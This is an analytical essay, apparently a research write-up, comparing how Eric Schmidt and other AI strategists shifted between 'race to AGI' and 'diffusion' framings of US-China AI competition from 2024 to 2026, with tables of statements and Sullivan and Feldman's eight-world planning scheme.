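Schmidt and Xu wrote together again in *China Could Dominate the Physical AI Future*, an essay on physical AI, particularly robots, that Time published on 3 March 2026. Schmidt and Xu (2026) argue that China has been catching up in AI models but is "pulling ahead" in robots. The essay does not mention AGI. It opens with the televised Lunar New Year gala, where humanoid robots from four Chinese companies danced, did parkour and acted in a comedy sketch.

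Robots need motors, sensors and batteries much like those in electric cars, and China's car industry has learned to make these parts cheaply in enormous numbers. Schmidt and Xu write that hardware costs have more than halved as a result. They estimate that China has 70% of the world market for lidar, the sensors that measure distance with laser light. The Chinese company Noetix sells a small humanoid robot for family companionship and education, with prices starting at $1,400. Since the 1970s, companies had mostly been limited to robots programmed for fixed tasks in controlled surroundings. AI models that process images and sound as well as text are now beginning to let robots handle situations they weren't programmed for.

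Schmidt and Xu argue that "whichever country deploys robots faster will collect more data", and that this data makes the robots better, which leads to more deployment. They write that China accounted for more than 80% of humanoid robot installations in 2025. Beijing, Wuhan, Shanghai and other cities are opening training sites that imitate a shop, a care home or a smart home, where robots practise and developers collect data in a standard form.

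If this is right, an early lead in using robots could grow by itself, much as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects an early lead in AI research to grow through recursive self-improvement. Ding's theory has no such mechanism. He argues that countries pull ahead slowly because they have trained more engineers, and that a country that starts late can still do well. Physical AI lets Schmidt keep describing an urgent race while writing about adoption, whether or not AGI is close.

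The loop works only if robots do useful things while they collect data. A robot performing a rehearsed dance produces little data about how to care for an old person. Schmidt and Xu concede that many Chinese humanoids cannot reliably do skilled tasks and that there is little consensus on when they will enter daily life. They give no total for the humanoids installed, so 80% could be a large share of a small number. They also cite the United States' lead in advanced simulation as a reason it might recover. That lead is a stronger objection to their argument than they allow, because if robots can learn most of what they need in simulation, the country with the most robots in real homes has much less of an advantage.

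They see other weaknesses in China's position, including waste among its more than 150 humanoid start-ups and dependence on foreign suppliers for some high-end motors. But they note that electric cars also began with state support and too many companies, and that the survivors became competitive worldwide.

Schmidt and Xu want the United States to rebuild its supply chain with allies, support open-source models for robots and put American robots to work on factory floors first. They also suggest joint ventures with Chinese firms, which might help Americans relearn how to manufacture. A year earlier, "Superintelligence Strategy", which Schmidt co-wrote, had recommended a drone supply that did not depend on Chinese parts. A government could allow joint ventures for household robots and forbid them for military drones, but the two use many of the same components, and Schmidt and Xu expect robots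 to fight on battlefields.

### "I want to win the AI race"

Schmidt discussed the essay that month with Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, at Diamandis's Abundance Summit. His claim about robots there was narrower than the essay's. According to a transcript published on 24 March (The Singju Post, 2026), he thought China was winning in cheap robots, which he called "fun toys" and a replacement for the dog, and said he was not talking about expensive or industrial ones. The essay, however, had cited China's share of the world's industrial robots, more than half, as a sign of its lead. That figure may show only that Chinese factories use many robots, which they can do without making the best ones.

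In the interview, he also endorsed the race more plainly than he had since his testimony to Congress in April 2025. "I want to win the AI race," he said, and he wanted the country to do "whatever it takes". He praised the government for making energy permits easier to get and asked for more highly skilled immigrants. His policies had changed less than his language, since he had asked for both measures in some form for years and both would also help with adoption.

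He then said that China was putting less into central computing and more into devices that would surround its people with AI, while Americans were "much more AGI/ASI centered, which is fine" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Seven months earlier he had co-written an op-ed objecting to that focus. "Fine" is weak evidence of a reversal, because it is one word in an answer about which AI companies would survive, and he could reply that the op-ed only criticised being "solely fixated" on AGI. But he did not repeat the criticism, despite an obvious opportunity to do so in front of an audience of technologists.

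Schmidt was more careful about recursive self-improvement, which he called interesting and terrifying but "not happening yet". To explain what he calls the San Francisco consensus, he described a company with a thousand excellent AI researchers that one day switches on AI systems that can do the same research. It can run as many of these systems as its electricity allows, perhaps a million, and they can measure their own progress because AI research has clear tests. He said people in San Francisco expected this within two or three years.

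Schmidt found part of their evidence convincing. A young programmer at a start-up he was involved with would write a description of what he wanted and a test for judging the result, start the system at seven in the evening and go to bed. The system finished at four in the morning. Schmidt thought the same work would once have taken ten Google programmers six months. But after a week reviewing research on self-improvement, he found that scientists did not agree on an approach and that the successful laboratory tests were limited demonstrations. To him, real self-improvement would mean a system that someone could tell to start, learn everything, discover things and report back.

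That is a demanding definition. "Superintelligence Strategy" was concerned with AI systems doing AI research without human help, and Aschenbrenner's argument requires only a tenfold speed-up. AI could reach either point long before it could respond to Schmidt's request. His "not yet" is therefore compatible with much of what the San Francisco consensus predicts, and gives little reassurance to someone who fears a lead in AI research.

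"Whatever it takes" is also hard to reconcile with MAIM, the theory in "Superintelligence Strategy" that rivals would sabotage any country that tried to take superintelligence for itself. Schmidt still hoped for cooperation. He thought a small disaster, such as a biological attack planned with AI, might have to happen before American and Chinese leaders would sit down together. He stressed that he was predicting this, not recommending it. Until then he was "not suggesting slowing anything down". In December 2024 he had wanted people to think seriously about unplugging a system that could improve itself. He may have kept that view for when such a system appears, but a country committed to winning would find it hard to act on.

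### A lead of six months

In May 2026 Schmidt spoke at an AI exposition in Washington held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank he founded. A video of the talk spread in China the next month, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised the talk in *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026). Schmidt said that he and others in government had worked hard to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and that the policy had seemed to work but was starting to fail. He said Chinese engineers had built top models on weaker hardware, including Huawei's Ascend chips, using software that got around its limits. He put the gap between the US and China at under six months and said that a year earlier he had thought it was one to two years.

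That recollection makes his estimates sound more orderly than they were. In November 2024 he had said the United States was falling behind, and by the summer of 2025 he had admitted that DeepSeek proved his two-year estimate wrong. His estimates may differ partly because he was comparing different things, since China can be ahead in electricity and behind in models. Still, his figures are not reliable as a series of measurements. He repeated the claim that summer. The Ukrainian news site ZN.ua reported it in *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»* ("China is only half a year behind us in AI"), alongside his warning about an electricity shortage.

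At the exposition he also said he disliked China's promotion of open-source AI because the technology was largely outside the control of the United States or anyone else. In December he had wanted the United States to lead in open source. He may want American open models to replace Chinese ones abroad, but they would be no easier to control once their weights were public.

In July he signed "We Must Act Now", an open letter organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. It warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Sunil (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*, reports that more than 200 economists and technology leaders signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, pioneers of modern AI who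 disagree sharply about its dangers. Since both could sign it, the letter is weak evidence of any one signatory's forecast, but it does show that Schmidt was willing to sign a warning about large-scale job losses.

By October he was giving company heads advice that would cause some of those job losses. On In Good Company, the podcast of the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he said that AI could eliminate much of the "coordination tax", the hours that managers spend in meetings passing information around (Fore, 2026, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*). He guessed that a company of 10,000 people had a couple of thousand it did not need, and said its leaders should find a legal and humane way to let them go. The July letter had called for steering AI "in a direction that complements humans".

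His account of the coordination tax is more specific about adoption than anything in the op-ed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think organisations are slow to change how they work, whereas Schmidt was describing a change that management could order quickly. But his evidence was one unnamed friend who had laid off 20% of his staff. It is too early to tell whether the company works better or will have to rehire some of them.

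InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same interview, again puts China about six months behind. It adds that Chinese developers use distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer can follow a leader closely this way but will find it hard to overtake them. Through distillation, American spending on the frontier also helps pay for the cheap Chinese models that Schmidt expects to spread, which is a reason to doubt that winning the frontier would be enough.

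On 22 October Schmidt told the Masters of Scale Summit in San Francisco that most countries would probably use Chinese models. China Daily (中国日报) reported this in *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). It also reported him saying that China was ahead on cost and speed of deployment, that the competition was not zero-sum and that China was not America's enemy. A Chinese state newspaper had reason to choose those remarks, but Schmidt had also insisted in March that China was a competitor and not an enemy.

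Neither framing quite covers the forecast about other countries. In Ding's theory, the country that uses a technology well gets the benefit, so if Indonesian companies adopt a free Chinese model, Indonesia gets most of the extra productivity. China would earn little from the model itself, but it might gain influence, for instance if foreign developers came to depend on its software or if millions of people got their answers from systems trained to follow Beijing's line. Schmidt has not said how large he thinks those gains would be.

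Schmidt has also not said how much a six-month lead, his most repeated figure of 2026, matters. In November 2024 he argued that even a few months could "get amplified" once AI worked as a scientist, so the importance of the lead depends on when he expects AI to start improving itself. If that happens soon, six months might matter enormously. Otherwise, China will have models as good as today's best American ones next spring, and the advantage will go to whoever uses them better.

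### Ten years away in November 2026

Schmidt returned to that question on Blackstone's podcast, *Inside Blackstone*. *71岁造火箭的谷歌前CEO施密特认输* (2026), a Chinese write-up that the portal Sina (新浪网) carried on 8 November, reports that he thought his profession was finished. He said that he had been among the best programmers at 22, and that AI now wrote code he could not have written then or since. AI's recent solutions to major problems in mathematics impressed him. He considered long reasoning, in which a model works for eight hours through more than a thousand steps, the breakthrough of the year.

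In 2024 Schmidt had predicted that models would follow a thousand-step recipe within five years. By his own account, it took about half that time. Even so, he did not expect superintelligence any sooner. People in San Francisco expected it in two years, but he said it might take ten because there was not enough computing power, not enough people and no adequate algorithm. In the summer of 2025 he had also expected it within ten years, so his date was, if anything, slightly later than before.

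His technical reason had hardly changed since the summer of 2025 either. On the Norwegian podcast he had said that a model given all the mathematics written by 1902 could not discover general relativity. He expected the real breakthrough when AI could apply ideas from one field to another, for example by using the laws of fluid dynamics to design a battery. The mathematical results were consistent with this view, because he had long argued that AI would do well where it could check its own answers. But nearly every human physicist would also fail the general relativity test, and AI researchers can improve a model without that level of ability.

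In the Blackstone interview, Schmidt described self-improvement more loosely than in March. He used "recursive self-improvement loop" to mean a system that writes code, learns how well it works and makes it better. By that definition, the software that improved while its programmer slept was already a small example. The interview therefore does not show that Schmidt had seen the process he said in March was missing. He also disagreed with people in Silicon Valley who feared that AI was learning too fast, though he wanted work on aligning it with human values to advance alongside its abilities.

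A few days later he turned to public opinion, one of the op-ed's main concerns. Elections that month had shown growing hostility to AI, and especially to data centres. "Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits," he told Axios, according to TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*. He added that the industry talked about the negatives and left out the positives. In August 2025 he and Xu had wanted companies to win people over with useful products, but by this account the products were already good enough and people had not heard about them.

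TechRadar objects that millions of people have used chatbots and know what they are good for, but can still dislike AI's effects around them. Events in Schmidt's own year support the objection. Students at the University of Arizona booed him when he brought up AI in a graduation speech. He later told employers that a fifth of their staff might be unnecessary, a prediction that better advertising would not make more popular with those workers.

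### The five questions, December 2025 and late 2026

| Question | The Time essay, December 2025 | Schmidt's statements, October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the prize? | AGI that could shift the balance of power, and the strongest economy through adoption | Faster science, companies that need far fewer people, and the world's choice of models |
| When does it come? | No date for AGI; adoption gains are already visible in China | Superintelligence in perhaps ten years; large changes inside companies now |
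| Is the lead lasting? | A lead at the frontier is not enough if others deploy AI better | The American lead is down to about six months |
| What is China pursuing? | Wide adoption, especially in manufacturing, and open models | Cheap open models for the world and fast deployment |
| What should the United States do first? | Compete on all fronts, with more energy, trained workers and open-source AI | No clear first priority for government; companies should automate how they are run |

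Throughout this period, Schmidt continued to support the op-ed's advice to use AI more widely and its view of China, but he stopped criticising American companies for their interest in AGI. The two pieces he wrote with Xu, in August 2025 and March 2026, concentrate on existing uses and machines, while he again presented AGI as a prize when he wrote or spoke alone. Although Schmidt signed the op-ed, its complaint about AGI may therefore have been more Xu's than his.

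## Other strategists who changed emphasis, and some who did not

Schmidt may have been part of a wider change of mood. In his New York Times column *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, David Wallace-Wells linked Schmidt's op-ed to Sam Altman's doubts about the term AGI. He also mentioned Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who had said in February that people talking about AGI were getting ahead of themselves and that economic growth was a better measure of progress. Wallace-Wells added that Leopold Aschenbrenner was now running a hedge fund. If all these people had moved from the race framing to the diffusion framing, Schmidt's shift would need no separate explanation.

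But the list mixes different kinds of cases. Nadella may never have put the race first, Altman was criticising a word, and Aschenbrenner had changed jobs. Under a stricter rule, a person counts as having shifted only if they put different framings first in two dated texts or statements of their own. Journalists' paraphrases and career moves do not count.

Schmidt meets this rule. In April 2025 he told Congress that the United States was in a race and needed "to get there first", but in August he and Xu gave priority to using existing AI. None of eight other prominent people in the debate clearly meets it.

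### Ben Buchanan

Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who was President Biden's special adviser on AI, comes closest. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show from 4 March 2025, he predicted "extraordinarily capable" AI systems within a couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency". He was more cautious than the episode's title suggests. He disliked the term AGI and doubted that anyone would quite build a system able to do almost any human cognitive task in the next four years or so, though he did expect something like it.

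Klein said that Washington's controlling priority seemed to be reaching AGI before China, and asked why. Buchanan answered that AGI would bring profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities. He quoted President Kennedy, who said in a 1962 speech that only a preeminent United States could help decide whether space became peaceful or a theatre of war. Buchanan's examples were more modest than Aschenbrenner's. AI would help a country break into its rivals' networks and defend its own, and it could search satellite images, which American agencies collect in far greater numbers than their analysts can look at. He clearly put the frontier first, though he did not say that the first country to reach AGI would stay ahead for good.

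That autumn he and Tantum Collins, a former technology director at the National Security Council, published *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) in Foreign Affairs. The essay, which uses neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence", proposes a deal between the American government and the AI industry. The government would help companies get electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies. In return, companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, and help officials understand its risks.

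Most of the essay's figures concern the government's side of the deal. Buchanan and Collins cite an estimate by Anthropic, which Buchanan advises, that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. China has installed over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity in a single month. They also cite a Georgetown study in which 70% of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, and warn that visa restrictions could send such researchers to China.

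Buchanan and Collins put adoption second in their essay, and nearly all of it is adoption by the security agencies. They argue from the history of the tank, as Schmidt and his co-authors did in their March 2025 paper. They say little about how ordinary companies should learn to use AI, which is the main concern of the diffusion framing. So mostly the vocabulary changed between March and November, and Buchanan had never liked the word that disappeared.

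He moved further towards adoption in an interview late that year, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He divided the competition with China into three contests: building the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them for national security. He thought the United States could win the first and still fall behind by losing the third. A lead in computing power only gave a country time, he said, and a country that wasted the time would get "zero points". He thought the Pentagon needed someone like Hyman Rickover, the admiral who brought nuclear power into the American navy.

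This resembles Schmidt's warning that December about winning the frontier and losing the era. Buchanan said he would never advise a country to "bank its entire future on superintelligence", but he would not advise it to give up preeminence either. He saw no sign that AI progress was slowing, so his turn to adoption did not come from a loss of faith in rapid progress. He thought AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had improved one of the core calculations used in training AI, was the best evidence so far of recursive self-improvement.

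His main policy never depended on AGI, so he could mention AGI or leave it out without changing what he wanted done. In 2020 he argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power, and he then worked on the export controls that the Biden administration imposed on advanced chips in 2022. Officials justified the controls by saying the chips could be used for nuclear weapons work and codebreaking.

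In May 2026, Buchanan wrote a New York Times op-ed with Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI. In its opening, which appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026), they warn of immediate risks to national security and predict that AI will help researchers design still more powerful AI. AI Law Wiki (2026) lists their recommendations as tighter controls on chip exports and compulsory safety audits for the strongest models, both of which concern frontier AI. Buchanan added an emphasis on military adoption but kept the rest of his earlier position, so this does not count as a shift.

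### Jake Sullivan in office

Readers could mistake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, for a strategist who changed emphasis if they took the race language in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) as his own. The column is based on an interview he gave to two journalists three days before he left office. It compares staying ahead in AI with the Manhattan Project and refers to "potentially God-like powers", but most of this wording is the columnists'. In the sentences they quote, Sullivan says that he is not a doomer and that the country must manage the risks in order to seize the opportunities. He also accepts a point the investor Marc Andreessen had made to him, that a national security adviser should care whether the world's AI applications run "on American rails", which is an argument for spreading American AI abroad.

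The column also reports that Biden's senior officials were blunter in private, and "basically said" that nothing mattered except keeping China from winning. If that is accurate, race thinking was stronger in the White House than its public documents suggest. But the column does not identify the officials.

Sullivan's speech three months earlier, introducing Biden's national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, is much better evidence of his position. *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024) describes a spectrum of expert opinion, from the view that AI would build on itself and transform the world within the decade to the view that progress would soon slow and the "last-mile work" of applying existing AI would matter most. Sullivan said the government had to prepare for the whole spectrum.

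The speech included measures for both racing and spreading AI use. Sullivan wanted chip controls, protection against espionage, and tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power. He also wanted the security agencies to put new systems to use soon after companies developed them. America could have the best team, he said, and still "lose because we didn't put it on the field". He thought safety rules would speed up adoption, because officials who did not trust a system would hesitate to use it. Trains on early railways had likewise run faster once safety standards gave people confidence.

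In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan recalled a September 2022 speech in which Sullivan called for as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. This earlier statement leans more towards a race, but a lead in chips is not the same as reaching AGI first, and Sullivan still wanted the chip lead in 2026.

### The eight worlds

Sullivan developed the idea of a spectrum into a planning method with Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the government. Their essay came out in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, and Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints it. Sullivan and Feldman argue that every confident policy on AI relies on unstated answers to three questions.

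The first question is how far AI will advance. It may reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, or it may remain "bounded and jagged", which means that progress stops for a long period and systems excel at mathematics or coding but struggle with judgement or physical work. The second question is how easily a rival can catch up. Catching up is easy if a rival can steal a model's weights, train its own model on a better model's answers, or get good results from older chips. It is hard if the frontier depends on hardware, data and expertise that nobody can copy quickly. The third question is whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on spreading AI use and waiting to imitate American advances.

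With two answers to each question, there are eight combinations, which Sullivan and Feldman call worlds.

| World | How far AI goes | Catching up | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it, while talking to China about losing control |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, take time over safety and earn other countries' trust |
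| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Keep up at the frontier and build defences against AI that many others will have |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Decide how to use a short lead; invest in robotics and spread American systems |
| Five | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Racing | Fund research and industry for the long term; push adoption at home and abroad |
| Six | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for medicine, education and industry; spread safe systems |
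| Seven | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Racing | Make spreading American AI a central part of foreign policy |
| Eight | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

World One is close to the race framing. Sullivan and Feldman think it might require a second Manhattan Project, with public money, military secrecy and wide powers over industry. The government would have to choose between one central project, which is easier to guard, and several competing labs, which might reach superintelligence sooner. It would also protect data centres against sabotage. The March 2025 paper had opposed both a Manhattan Project and the fortifying of data centres. If the United States won, it would have to decide whether to stop others from reaching superintelligence, which is what the paper expected China to fear.

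In World Two, the United States could win the same prize with no rival close behind, so it could slow down on its own to let safety work catch up. But Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if America succeeded, which could turn World Two into World One.

In World Three, being first is worth less because everyone soon has the same systems, including terrorists and hostile states. Sullivan and Feldman still favour racing, because even a short period behind would leave the United States exposed and, if progress keeps compounding, whoever arrives first also starts on the next advance first. Funding the race would be difficult, though, since investors dislike funding discoveries that competitors can copy within months. In World Four, the United States might instead hold back to avoid setting off such a spread, but China could be racing in secret.

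The last four worlds are closer to the diffusion framing, especially Seven and Eight, where no country can keep a breakthrough to itself for long. There, Sullivan and Feldman would have American development agencies finance data centres and networks abroad. In World Seven, they would also consider publishing safe versions of important models. They compare World Eight to the contest over 5G mobile networks, in which deployment and scale mattered most.

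Sullivan and Feldman, however, mainly use "diffusion" to mean the spread of American systems to other countries, whereas Jeffrey Ding uses it to mean a country's own ability to use a technology throughout its economy. America could sell AI to half the world while its own small manufacturers barely used it. In World Five, Sullivan and Feldman do call for "aggressive adoption" at home, but they say little about the training and reorganisation it would take.

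Under this scheme, the case for export controls varies from world to world. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten them as far as officials could enforce them. In World Three, their value depends on why copying is easy. If China makes its own good chips, the controls achieve almost nothing, but if Chinese labs are copying American models, the controls still gain time. In World Seven, they might hurt American efforts to spread AI abroad.

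To turn the scheme into a plan, officials would first pick the world they think is most likely and test each policy against it. Then they would look for ways to avoid disaster in the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones. They would prefer policies that work in several worlds or that they can reverse, and avoid those that would do great harm if the first guess was wrong. For example, more electricity is needed in all eight worlds, but a Manhattan Project makes sense in only one. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the world was changing, such as a new Chinese investment programme, and the government would keep a plan ready for each case.

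The three questions are less independent than they appear in the table. Recursive self-improvement could make catching up hard, and China's decision to race depends on what its leaders think about the other two. Sullivan and Feldman accept some of this, and add that American policy can also move the country from one world to another. They never say which world they consider most likely, which is a bigger limitation. An official who starts from World One will reach a position close to Aschenbrenner's, while one who starts from World Eight will have more in common with Ding. Officials can use the scheme to find out why they disagree, but not to settle who is right.

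In a February interview, PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), Sullivan said that the heads of major American labs would place us in World One, where the winner would "take a heck of a lot". But he found it "totally credible" that copying would stay easy, because American labs were telling him how quickly Chinese companies could train on the outputs of American models. He wanted the country to bet both on language models and on models that map the physical world, which some researchers think robots need. He was firmer about computing power, which he called the single most important ingredient, and he criticised the Trump administration for letting some advanced chips go to China.

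He also consistently supported talking to Beijing. In an August 2025 podcast interview, which 80,000 Hours republished, he argued for "managed competition", in which the two countries compete hard but keep enough guardrails to prevent a war. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, returned to the November 2024 joint statement in which Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. He told PBS that the statement had taken nearly a year to negotiate. He wanted Trump and Xi to build on it.

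Sullivan's January 2026 essay is a more careful version of his October 2024 speech. In both, he makes the choice of framing depend on facts that nobody yet knows. His position did not shift, which shows that a strategist can recommend both preparing for superintelligence and using today's AI without having changed sides.

### David Sacks

On 9 August 2025, ten days before Schmidt and Xu's op-ed, White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". In the post, which Marginal Revolution reprinted in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he argued against a fast takeoff, the idea that the leading AI would improve itself and leave all others behind. His evidence was that the leading models scored about the same on standard tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths instead of one becoming best at everything.

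He drew optimistic conclusions from this. Five American companies were competing at the frontier, which he thought would help the country win the AI race and prevent any one company or government from controlling AI. He said open models offered 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost, and he wanted more American companies to make them because China had gone "all-in". He expected start-ups to earn money by solving "last mile" problems for particular industries. People would still have to set AI's goals, supply the context and check the results, so he called predictions of mass unemployment "as overhyped as AGI itself". According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), his main point was that the fear of one dominant model now looked far-fetched.

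Sacks's observations are good evidence that no company had begun a fast takeoff by August 2025, but much weaker evidence that none would later. Aschenbrenner expected self-improvement to take off only after AI could do the work of AI researchers, which he dated to around 2027, and several companies could easily stay level until then. Sacks acknowledged that the situation "could change". His point about people supplying goals and checks became dated sooner, since the overnight programming that impressed Schmidt the following March needed little of either.

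Much of the post fits the diffusion framing, including Sacks's enthusiasm for open models and practical applications. But it would mark a shift only if he had earlier said that the race to AGI came first. The closest evidence from before August suggests otherwise. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July while he was its AI adviser, left out AGI.

Sacks did not change much afterwards. In November, he blamed the public's hostility to AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025). In January 2026, he warned that pessimism could lose the United States the AI race (Fortune, 2026). Schmidt and Xu had also worried that gloomy talk was turning Americans against AI, but they partly blamed the industry's own obsession with AGI.

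Sacks used the word "race" throughout. Marginal Revolution's text shows that he wanted America to win the race but did not think it would end with one company or country far ahead. Counting uses of "race" would group him with Aschenbrenner, even though he was attacking Aschenbrenner's central forecast.

### Alexandr Wang and Sam Altman

In January 2025 Wang's company, Scale AI, told President Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America had to win the "AI war". Two months later Wang co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" with Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks. Leicht pointed out at the time, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, that Scale had recently won a landmark defence contract for AI. That summer Wang left Scale to lead Meta's new superintelligence laboratory.

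The advertisement calls for victory, while Hendrycks and colleagues warn in the paper that trying to win sole control of superintelligence would provoke sabotage. But both treat the most powerful AI as what the two countries are fighting over, so the change does not bring Wang any closer to the diffusion framing. His job at Meta cannot show what he believed, but it contrasts with Schmidt's position. In August, Schmidt and Xu criticised Silicon Valley's spending on AGI, citing, among other examples, the signing bonuses at Meta, where Wang, Schmidt's co-author from March, was now in charge of the superintelligence effort.

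The case that Altman changed emphasis rests on a few words. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he described OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* summarises his forecast as several feedback loops working together: AI improves research, research produces better AI and robots, and the robots build the infrastructure for the next generation. In August he questioned the term AGI and, according to Wallace-Wells, expected steady progress along the same upward path, without a sudden jump. He also agreed that AI was in a bubble, which would cost some investors a lot but leave something useful behind, as the railway bubble had.

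These statements are more compatible than they look. "The Gentle Singularity" already described a change that people might barely notice from one month to the next, and steady exponential progress can still lead to superintelligence. Someone can also find the term "AGI" useless because it is vague, or because the more interesting goal lies beyond it. Altman's August remarks are not a shift, because he did not say that the country should put wide use of AI ahead of advancing the frontier.

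Altman did not start to sound like a sceptic either. In the late 2025 interview with Buchanan, ChinaTalk's host recalled Altman saying that OpenAI would be doing something wrong if it were not the first company to replace its chief executive with an AI. That ambition seems hard to reconcile with having stopped believing in very powerful AI, but the host did not date the remark, so it cannot settle whether Altman changed his emphasis after August.

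### Ding, Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Jeffrey Ding has probably kept his emphasis on diffusion. His 2024 book relies on industrial history, so a new model from OpenAI gives him little reason to change his mind unless it shows that AI is unlike earlier general-purpose technologies. However, the book establishes only what he thought in 2024, so it cannot prove that he has held the view since.

Aschenbrenner's later career is weak evidence of whether he changed his emphasis. By August 2025 he was running a $1.5 billion hedge fund that invested in AI and had made a 47% profit in the first half of the year. Wallace-Wells remarked that he no longer seemed to be working on safety and catastrophic risk. But Aschenbrenner had predicted enormous spending on chips, data centres and power in his 2024 essays, and someone who still believed those predictions would have good reason to invest in AI, as would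 someone who expected AI to spread slowly and profitably through ordinary businesses. His returns also do not show which of these views is right, because AI shares can rise without a decisive advantage or a war over superintelligence.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has focused instead on how fast the frontier should move. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), he argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because slowing more would let China pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Chinese projects would take risks with AI that American companies are carefully preventing. Even if China avoided an accident, Amodei writes, it could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

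Aschenbrenner had also argued in 2024 that a lead allows time for caution. Schmidt estimated that the American lead in 2026 was about six months. If he is right, Amodei's rule would let American companies delay for up to six months in total, and perhaps less in practice, because nobody can measure the lead exactly and the companies would want to keep a margin.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that "lead" is too vague to support the argument. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more of its factories. Drones need minerals, engineers and assembly lines as well as software. He asks what one side could do to the other, on what scale and for how long. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when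 he turns to China, he assumes that AI will obey whichever government owns it.

The first objection is stronger, because without an answer to it a company could not tell how long it was allowed to slow down. The second is less damaging than Bauschard suggests, because Amodei names loss of control and Chinese domination as separate dangers, and a government that does not know which will happen has to plan for both. Bauschard's list of factories, energy and engineers is close to what diffusion authors would say, but it does not come from Amodei, who still put competition at the frontier first and asked how to make it safer.

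### Who moved, and in which direction

| Person | Earlier | Later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt | April 2025: the country must "get there first" | August 2025: use existing AI; December 2025: compete on all fronts | Shifted from race to diffusion, then combined them |
| Ben Buchanan | March 2025: AGI-like systems are near and America must lead | November 2025: keep the lead, then adopt AI in national security; May 2026: frontier risks | No shift; more stress on military adoption |
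| Jake Sullivan | October 2024: prepare for fast or slow progress, and deploy quickly | January 2026: plan for eight worlds | No shift |
| David Sacks | July 2025: no AGI in the White House plan, which is not his own statement | August 2025: no fast takeoff; January 2026: pessimism could lose the race | No shift shown |
| Alexandr Wang | January 2025: win the "AI war" | March 2025: deter any bid for sole control of superintelligence | No shift to diffusion |
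| Sam Altman | June 2025: superintelligence research comes first | August 2025: AGI is not a very useful term | No shift |
| Jeffrey Ding | 2024: diffusion decides national power | No later text compared | Probably steady |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024: superintelligence decides national power | August 2025: running an AI hedge fund, which is not a statement | No shift shown |
| Dario Amodei | No earlier text compared | September 2026: slow down only by the size of the lead | Cannot be classed; puts the frontier first |

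Collins and Feldman do not appear in the table because each has only one joint essay to judge by.

On this evidence, Schmidt is unusual. Several people are in the table because someone had suggested they were changing their minds, which should have made shifts easy to find and makes this result a little more persuasive. The result also gives reason to doubt that there was a general change of view in August 2025, when Schmidt, Sacks and Altman all said something sceptical about AGI within a few weeks of GPT-5's release.

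We can't infer from the table what share of all AI strategists have shifted, because nine people are too few and they are not independent of one another. Buchanan served in the White House while Sullivan was national security adviser, and they still use some of the same examples, such as the safety rules that let American trains run faster. Schmidt and Wang signed the same paper. All nine also work in the United States, so the table doesn't cover strategists in Europe or China.

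The rule detects a change in what someone puts first but misses slower shifts, such as Buchanan's growing concern with the Pentagon. It also misses the change in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who still put adoption first but gave recursive self-improvement much more attention in 2026 than in 2025. The rule is also more likely to detect shifts in people who publish often. Schmidt has written or spoken about AI and China almost every month since early 2025, which gives a reader many more chances to find him putting different things first. If Ding or Amodei had written or spoken as often, one of them might look less steady.

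## What drove the shifts

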